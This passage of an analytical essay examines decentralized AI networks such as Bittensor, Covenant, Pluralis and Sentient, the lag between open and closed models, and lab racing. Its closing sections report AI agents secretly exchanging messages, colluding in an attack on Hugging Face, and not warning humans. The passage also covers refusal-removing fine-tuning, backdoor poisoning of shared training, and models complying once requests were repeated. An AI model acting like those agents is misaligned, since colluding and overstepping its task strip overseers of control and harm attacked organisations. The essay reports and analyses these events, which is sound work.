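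Decentralization doesn't protect the gamblers whether the Foundation overrules the vote or accepts it. If the Foundation overrules the vote, the network's good behavior depends on the Foundation, a small group of the kind Goertzel has always distrusted. If it accepts the vote, good behavior depends on the people who own the most tokens.

The gambling service is a bigger problem if an AGI takes its values from its tasks, because the network is then paying its future AGI to learn that exploiting addicts is good work. If tasks don't shape an AGI's values, neither running the gambling service nor curing a disease teaches it anything about right and wrong.

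Members who disagree can leave, as Ocean Protocol did in October 2025. In response, the Alliance's board sought legal advice about the consequences, according to a Superintelligence Alliance statement. Leaving lets members keep to their principles, but a harmful service would then face fewer opponents.

The council's proposals offer a better solution. It wanted an independent ethics body with the power to enforce its decisions, a blockchain court where people could challenge decisions anonymously, and citizens' assemblies. It also suggested a safety badge, but casinos would have no reason to want one. An ethics body could stop the gambling service if it controlled something the provider needed, such as access to the payment contract, and if token holders could not abolish it. Its members could come from many countries, perhaps drawn by lot, so power would still be widely shared. But the protection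 would come from the body's duty to people outside the market, which a blockchain does not provide.

### What would count as confirmation

A single beneficial AGI built by a closed laboratory would disprove the claim that beneficial AGI must be decentralized, and a single harmful AGI from a decentralized network would disprove the claim that decentralization is enough. Testing the weaker claim that decentralization improves the odds would require comparing decentralized and centralized development, using a measure of benefit agreed on beforehand. "Joy, Growth and Freedom" is a start, but someone would have to decide how to weigh joy against freedom.

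The council proposed testing the institutions by whether an independent body stops at least one of the Foundation's own projects for ethical or safety reasons. A harder test would be a case like the gambling service, in which the majority loses money, the service really ends, and the losers do not dissolve the body that ended it. Success would be good evidence that the network can control harmful services, but little evidence about the values of an AGI.

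Researchers could test whether decentralization makes AGI benevolent by using Hyperon, which is open, so anyone can copy it. They might train thirty copies with the same code and computing power. A small closed team would train ten on a narrow set of tasks, a similar team would train another ten on tasks from all over the world, and the open network would train the last ten. Testers who did not know which group had trained each copy would then offer every copy profitable ways to harm people, including some in situations that appeared unmonitored.

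If the network's copies refused more often than both other groups, that would support the founders' view. If they refused no more often than the copies that a closed team had taught with varied tasks, the benefit would seem to come from variety, which a corporation could provide by hiring more widely. Copies of a weak system may behave well only because they are weak, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment as Hyperon became more capable to see whether the difference remained.

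## Other blockchain networks for open AI

SingularityNET's founders expected AGI to grow out of trade between AI services. Several newer networks also promise open AI but pursue it in other ways. Bittensor pays people to produce AI outputs and to rate them. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Covenant AI have trained language models on computers that belong to many owners. Sentient wants the people who contribute to a model to own it together.

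### How Bittensor pays for AI

In *BitTensor* (2020), Rao, Steeves and colleagues proposed a market in which AI systems set one another's prices over the internet. They argued that markets could produce machine intelligence efficiently, as with other commodities.

Bittensor now consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 of them. A subnet's creator sets the task and the rules for judging it, and payment then works as follows:

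1. **Miners** do the task, for example by answering questions.
2. **Validators** test the miners' work and score it.
3. About every 72 minutes, a program called Yuma Consensus combines the scores. Each validator's score counts in proportion to its stake, which includes tokens that other people have staked on it. The program finds the stake-weighted median, the score with half the stake on either side, and pulls outlying scores back to it.
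4. The network issues new tokens. Miners share 41 percent of them according to their combined scores. Validators share another 41 percent and earn more if they agree with the majority. The subnet's creator gets the remaining 18 percent.

Suppose five validators with equal stakes score a miner. Four give it 20 points, and the fifth, who secretly owns the miner, gives it 90. The median, weighted by stake, is 20, so the program cuts the 90 to 20. If the fifth validator holds 60 percent of the stake, the median is 90 and the inflated score stands. Rao conceded in *Bittensor* that peer ranking alone cannot resist collusion and relied on incentives that reward honest scoring, which work only if no group of colluders holds most of the stake.

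Bittensor's scores also measure agreement among validators, which may differ from quality. *HadAgent* (2026), which proposes a rival system, objects that Bittensor's consensus is "fundamentally subjective".

At March 2026 prices, the network issued about $1.2 million worth of new tokens a day. Participants therefore earn money even if no customer buys anything, as long as investors keep buying the token.

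### Stake counts for more than performance

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) studied daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake and received about 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake, enough to set the median, as the fifth validator did.

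They also measured how closely rewards correlated with stake and with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake but only 0.10 to 0.30 with performance. For validators, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.50 with performance.

Lui and Sun measured performance by validators' own ratings and agreement, so the weak link between performance and pay may partly reflect a poor measure. Wallets also don't correspond to individual people, since one rich investor can own several and a validator's wallet may represent many small holders. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, but they also reported a finding in Bittensor's favor, that larger and older subnets were less concentrated. They proposed capping the stake that counts at the 88th percentile of wallets.

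Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided the split. Now each subnet has its own token, which people buy by depositing TAO, Bittensor's main token, in a pool. Subnets that attract more money receive more of the new TAO, which can attract still more money.

Maymin showed that this raises small subnets' token prices automatically. If a subnet's participants put newly issued TAO into its pool, the price rises by about twice the ratio of the deposit to the pool. Ten TAO raise the price by about 2 percent in a pool of 1,000 but by only 0.02 percent in a pool of 100,000. Over 13 months, tokens of small subnets outperformed those of large ones by about one percentage point a day. The gap fell by more than half after Bittensor halved the supply of new tokens in December 2025, as his formula predicts.

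A rising subnet token is therefore weak evidence that the subnet's AI has improved. Maymin, who co-owns a project on the network, studied returns, not ownership, so his results don't show whether stake is still as concentrated as Lui and Sun found.

### Three keys

Power over Bittensor's rules is more concentrated than its stake. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades and other privileged operations, and "There is no on-chain voting today". Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) had promised to move control gradually from the foundation to the community, starting with a Senate of leading validators that had to approve proposals. The developers have since removed the Senate's vote from the software.

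Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a replacement that was not yet in operation. Two of three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal, and a group of at most 32 could then block it. Sixteen seats would go to the largest stakers and sixteen to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. A proposal would take effect unless at least 51 percent voted against it. If that means 51 percent of all 32 seats, blocking a proposal would take 17 votes, so neither group could do it alone. Seats in both groups would depend on wealth, so the plan has the same weakness as token voting on SingularityNET.

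In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, soon after training the largest model on the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets, taken away its moderation rights and sold tokens to put pressure on it. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. Even if Steeves is right about his own powers, a small group could still use the three keys to change the rules for everyone.

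### Training one model on many owners' machines

Developers usually train a large model in one data center, where the chips share their changes to the weights several times a second. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that at a typical upload speed, each update of a model with 671 billion parameters would take eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

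Researchers have found four main ways around the problem:

- **Communicate less often.** Each participant trains a copy of the model alone for many steps before everyone averages the changes. One experiment used up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of participants, and Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests that 10,000 of them would need about six times as much computing as a data center for the same result.
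- **Send less.** Participants round off their changes or send only the largest ones.
- **Split the model.** Each participant holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Larger models suit this method better, because computing grows faster than communication as the layers get wider.
- **Distribute the practice.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Many computers can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy, so they rarely have to wait for one another.

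Hugging Face noted in a slide presentation that developers can combine the first three, because each saves communication in a different way.

Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using the first two methods. Thirty providers contributed computing power, and up to 14 machines on three continents worked at once, according to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024). The machines shared their changes every 100 steps and sent 8 bits per number instead of the usual 32, which together cut communication 400-fold.

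Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, went much further with a model of 72 billion parameters. For every 4,096 numbers in an update, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept a record of what they had not sent and added most of it to their next update. They also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had shared everything at every step. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

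Prime Intellect and Nous Research had approved participants in advance for their earlier runs, but anyone with the hardware could join this one. A validator on Bittensor checked whether each update made the model better at predicting text. To catch people who copied someone else's work, it also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. This test is more objective than those of most subnets, but it doesn't show whether the model will behave well. A participant could submit a useful update that also teaches the model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase. Goertzel and Pitt had worried about similar sabotage of a volunteer-run OpenCog. Averaging the updates would weaken the attack but might not remove it.

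Although "anyone" could take part, the group was also small in practice. Participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips, and an average of about 17 participants contributed to each round. They exchanged their updates through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare.

The finished model answered 67.1 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in its own data centers on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent but did better on several other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning. The result shows that the method works, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so roughly matching it does not bring the network close to the best models of 2026.

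Pluralis used much more ordinary hardware. In *Agora* (2026), it reported training an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 computers, most of them with consumer graphics processors. Participation is open, but each participant held only one piece of the model, so nobody ever had the complete weights. No participant can leak such a model or secretly build a harmful version, which answers part of Alexander's objection to openness. But if the pieces stay separate, outsiders can't study the weights for flaws either.

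### How far the networks are from the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4. Epoch's rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training text. By that rule, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range of those earlier internet-trained models.

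Epoch AI found that the scale of decentralized training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. At those rates the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the growth would last, because the networks would have to attract far more hardware. Folding@home, a protein research project that was the largest to run on volunteers' computers, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. A network with as much money invested in hardware as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could train a frontier-scale model. Epoch AI still thought decentralized projects were unlikely to catch up this decade.

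These networks are therefore too small to counterbalance the leading companies, although they may produce useful open models that lag behind those companies' models. More than 800 machines in a decentralized network helped with the reinforcement learning described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), but Prime Intellect trained its next large project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

Large companies may also spread training over several places without giving up any control. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a training run across a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of how governments might respond, treats this kind of training as separate from community training over the internet. It also notes that large data centers are useful to regulators because they are easy to detect. Hibbard expected governments to find dangerous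 projects partly because AI needed so much hardware. Successful training on thousands of scattered computers would make such projects harder to find.

### Sentient and the hidden fingerprint

Sentient tries to let owners charge for a model while keeping it downloadable. Its method, described in *OML* (2024) by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, hides "fingerprints" in the model. Before release, the owner trains the model to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. If a company later sells a service based on the model without paying, the owner can ask the service one of these questions and recognize the model by its answer.

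The owner needs many fingerprints because a company that has seen one question can block it. The fingerprints must also survive removal attempts, unless removing them seriously damages the model. The designers want later versions to keep the fingerprints of earlier ones, so that people can prove which models a new one came from. Such proof could help share income among successive contributors.

But a fingerprint only proves that someone used the model. Somebody must still make the user pay. A model that someone runs privately may never be tested with a secret question. Fingerprinting also doesn't stop anyone from using the model to do harm. Whoever holds the secret questions has power over the contributors' income, so shared ownership depends on how the contributors share or supervise access to those questions.

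### Control and reasons

| Project | What is decentralized | Who still holds control | Largest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | Producing and scoring AI work | Holders of the Opentensor Foundation's three keys, and large stakers | 128 subnets in March 2026 |
| Covenant AI | Training, open to anyone with the hardware | The team that designed the run, and the validator that selected updates | 72 billion parameters |
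| Prime Intellect | Training, first by approved participants and later by anyone | The company, which chose the model and the method | 10 billion parameters from scratch; further training of a 32-billion-parameter model |
| Nous Research | Training by approved participants | Whoever approves the participants | 40 billion parameters |
| Pluralis Research | Training, and possession of the weights | The company, which designed the run | 8.6 billion parameters |
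| Sentient | Distribution and, in its plan, ownership | Whoever holds the fingerprints | A method and a software library |

Of these projects, Bittensor makes the clearest safety argument. Opentensor Foundation's *The Bittensor Delegates Charter* states that "excessive centralization of AI poses the greatest risk to the human race." OpenAI's founders had a similar fear about Google. The charter's signatories promised to put Bittensor's governance in the hands of the many, but the foundation's three keys fall well short of that promise. The signatories also mentioned long-term existential risk and pledged to oppose harmful uses, but spreading control does not explain how anyone would stop an AI that had escaped control.

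The training projects mostly cite fairness and cost as their reasons. Lidin and colleagues wanted to cut costs and "democratize participation", Prime Intellect wanted to show that others besides large corporations could train large models, and Pluralis wanted to use idle hardware. Sentient argues for fairness to a model's owners. Allen and colleagues found similar hopes for lower costs and more transparency across the field.

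The charter mentions neither the early AGI builders nor OpenAI. Lidin and colleagues cite none of the earlier writers on open AGI, and they cite OpenAI's researchers only for technical work. SingularityNET has a documented link through Goertzel to the arguments of 2008 to 2012, but for Bittensor and Covenant AI these documents show only a resemblance to those arguments.

Gensyn, another company working on decentralized training, suggests that cheaper computing would let researchers "once again openly share novel research" because they would no longer have to earn back the cost of training. But cheaper computing would not remove competition, which was OpenAI's main reason for keeping GPT-4's design secret. A network that pays its contributors also needs income, and Sentient uses its fingerprints to collect it.

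## Evidence on spread, concentration and racing since 2015

Critics predicted that openness would spread dangerous abilities and push developers into a race. Supporters expected it to prevent a monopoly, and some also expected many AIs to restrain one another. The large laboratories and the companies that publish model weights provide better evidence than the blockchain networks, which are too small to show who was right.

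### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Under a stricter rule that required the open model's score to be higher, the lag was six months.

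The lag varies by subject, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, makes clear. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it for cybersecurity alone, and published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What the tests measured | Period or date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
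| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't establish a trend because they come from different tests. They may also be too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models.

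The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. On short cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier by Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. On longer simulated attacks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

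Open models can trail closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable if the leading closed models have just made a jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. AISI also cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

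Powerful abilities have spread, as predicted, with a delay of several months. The delay used to be longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a machine-learning test, Meta's open model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4.

AISI regards the delay before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. That delay is short compared with the six months that safety work took in Bostrom's example. If a closed laboratory paused for six months to do such work, open models would, on Epoch AI's average, catch up before it finished.

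### The worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, called this "malicious fine-tuning". An attacker who has a finished model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further. Earlier studies had mostly measured how often the released model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about an altered model.

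They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. First they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. Then they trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

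The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a "High" rating means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

- **Biology, OpenAI's tests:** The altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
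- **Biology, outside tests:** On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.
- **Cybersecurity:** No version did better than o3. None completed a simulated network attack without hints, and neither did o3. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

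OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also checked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but not all of the study's weaknesses favor the company. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. The study could also make gpt-oss look too safe, because the training sets were small, the model had only simple tools, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in an attack.

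The main difficulty is that new models are compared with models that are already public. If each new open model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, no single release adds much, but ten add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned of this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase. They also expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

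Their result was therefore reassuring about only one model in 2025. A year later, AISI ran GLM-5.2 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did not finish, but it got as far as a leading closed model from the previous November. The two sets of simulations differ, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much open models improved.

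### What is known about real misuse

Removing or bypassing a model's safeguards takes little effort. Wallace and colleagues noted that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive cyber operations "without pushback" when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it.

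In October 2026, Epoch AI reported stronger evidence of what attackers could do. It found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The model did so for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

All of these are tests, and neither AISI nor Wallace and colleagues describe a serious attack that criminals carried out with an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of people using language models to write phishing messages and attack code, but those reports came from OpenAI, which can monitor its own customers but not people who run downloaded models. Misuse of open models is therefore harder to document than misuse of closed ones, so the shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

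Goertzel and Pitt had hoped that few malicious people would have the skill to turn public knowledge into working technology. Capable models now supply much of that skill, so this obstacle has become smaller. It is not yet known whether the spread of open models will lead to a catastrophe.

### Who can train a frontier model

OpenAI's founders feared that Google would get far ahead of everyone else. So far it hasn't, and OpenAI may have helped to prevent that. In Epoch AI's index, the best models that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April 2026 were within about four points of one another. But these four companies kept the weights of those models private, so the multipolar world that has emerged is one of a few large companies.

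Below them, open weights have affected competition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in the industry analysis *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

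Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the number of calculations a developer used to train a model, show how different it is to lead and to follow:

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
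| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Epoch AI calls its computing estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. If they are roughly right, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about six months later with little more than a hundredth of the computing. Kimi K2.5 also used less than a third as much computing as GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher. The computing needed to match an existing level of capability falls quickly, but reaching a new level first still takes a great deal of it.

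Developers who are behind may also depend on the leading ones. The Decoder suggested that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, might explain why Kimi K3 trails the American models. A developer who uses distillation can catch up cheaply but has more trouble getting ahead.

Most people cannot train even a model that trails the frontier. Kimi K2.5 took about ten times as much computing as Covenant-72B, the largest model that participants had trained openly over the internet. The open models closest to the frontier in Epoch AI's table come from a handful of Chinese companies, which can stop publishing their models. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as a paid service. Meta published Llama 3 405B but withheld the weights of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026.

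Someone who downloads a model is more independent than any customer of a closed service, but downloading it does not let them build the next model or influence what it will be like. Open weights have given many people access to models, but have given only a few more companies the ability to build new ones. This is close to what Hibbard expected in 2016, when he predicted a few large AIs and asked for public supervision of their owners.

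### What laboratories say about racing

The critics were right that developers would race. The clearest sign that competition weakens precautions came from Anthropic, which had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the race model, a leader with a small margin also takes fewer precautions.

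In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to accept evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

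In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on early warning. Outside evaluators could provide that warning, but they could not make anyone slow down. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, a launch its commitment allowed.

Statements like these are weak evidence about motives, because a company near the front has something to gain if everyone slows down, and all of these companies want to look responsible. Actions that cost money are better evidence, and OpenAI took two in September. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in tests.

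Racing does not rule out restraint, contrary to the harshest forecasts. But OpenAI stopped after its own systems had misbehaved, whereas Bostrom had hoped that the leading developer would use its lead to find such problems before they caused trouble.

The critics' narrower claim, that openness causes the race, has little support. The leading laboratories have raced while keeping their best models and most of their methods secret. Open models add to the commercial pressure on these laboratories, and Altman acknowledged after DeepSeek's success that OpenAI's lead would shrink. But there is no evidence that the leaders would have been more careful without that pressure.

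### Why OpenAI's own effect is hard to isolate

Hoffman and Yudkowsky blamed OpenAI for making the race worse. Testing this would require knowing how AI would have developed without OpenAI. Google already owned DeepMind in 2015, its researchers published much of their work, and computing power was getting cheaper anyway.

OpenAI also influenced its competitors by publishing research, competing for researchers, and showing with ChatGPT how many people would use a chatbot. Only the publishing was a form of openness, and the burst of competition in 2023 followed products whose weights were secret. People who had left OpenAI also founded two of its main rivals, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, though they might have built competing companies anyway.

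The speed at which others caught up is a rough test of how well secrecy works. OpenAI kept back the main details of how it built GPT-4, and open models needed more than a year to match it. It was similarly secretive about o1-preview, its first reasoning model, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, a capable open reasoning model, though it did not catch up completely. Secrecy did not prevent imitation in either case, and it seems to have delayed rivals less in the second. But these cases can't show how much sooner rivals would have caught up if OpenAI had published everything.

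OpenAI probably made commercial competition start sooner. The evidence does not show how much sooner, or whether OpenAI's early openness mattered as much as its later products.

### When AIs had a chance to stop one another

Altman, like Goertzel and Pitt before him, hoped that many AIs would stop a bad one. An accident in July 2026 gave a large group of AI agents a chance to do so. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages without permission, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents persuaded and helped one another.

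At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the shared message board, and over 90 percent quickly took part. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help the group and tended to help their "peers". According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case, agents in at least twenty transcripts considered whether to join in this or other cheating, and three considered warning humans. METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn anyone.

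In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that before the investigation she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately, when in fact hundreds had worked together. Goertzel and Pitt wanted a "mutually supportive" community, but the strong support among these agents spread the misconduct because none was willing to oppose the rest.

The agents were also very similar. About 95 percent were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the others were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They worked on the same kind of test, many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they read the same messages. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. The case is a good example of a shared flaw, but it provides little evidence about AIs from rival developers with different training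 and conflicting goals. Altman's prediction about such a mixed population remains untested.

Similar agents may still be the more realistic case. A few companies make the most capable models, and each can run thousands of copies of its models at once, so millions of agents might run on only five or six different models.

The investigators could not read all the material in their six days at OpenAI, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyze it. They found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The same model had taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading. They noticed no specific lie, and they thought the investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI help.

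OpenAI responded by tightening central control. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* lists stricter isolation, less internet access, closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning and a faster way to pause work after an alert.

Altman's idea had one small success. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open model from a different company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports him, since the model attacked after a fix was written but before it was installed. A good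 AI can help write the fix sooner, but millions of people still have to install it.
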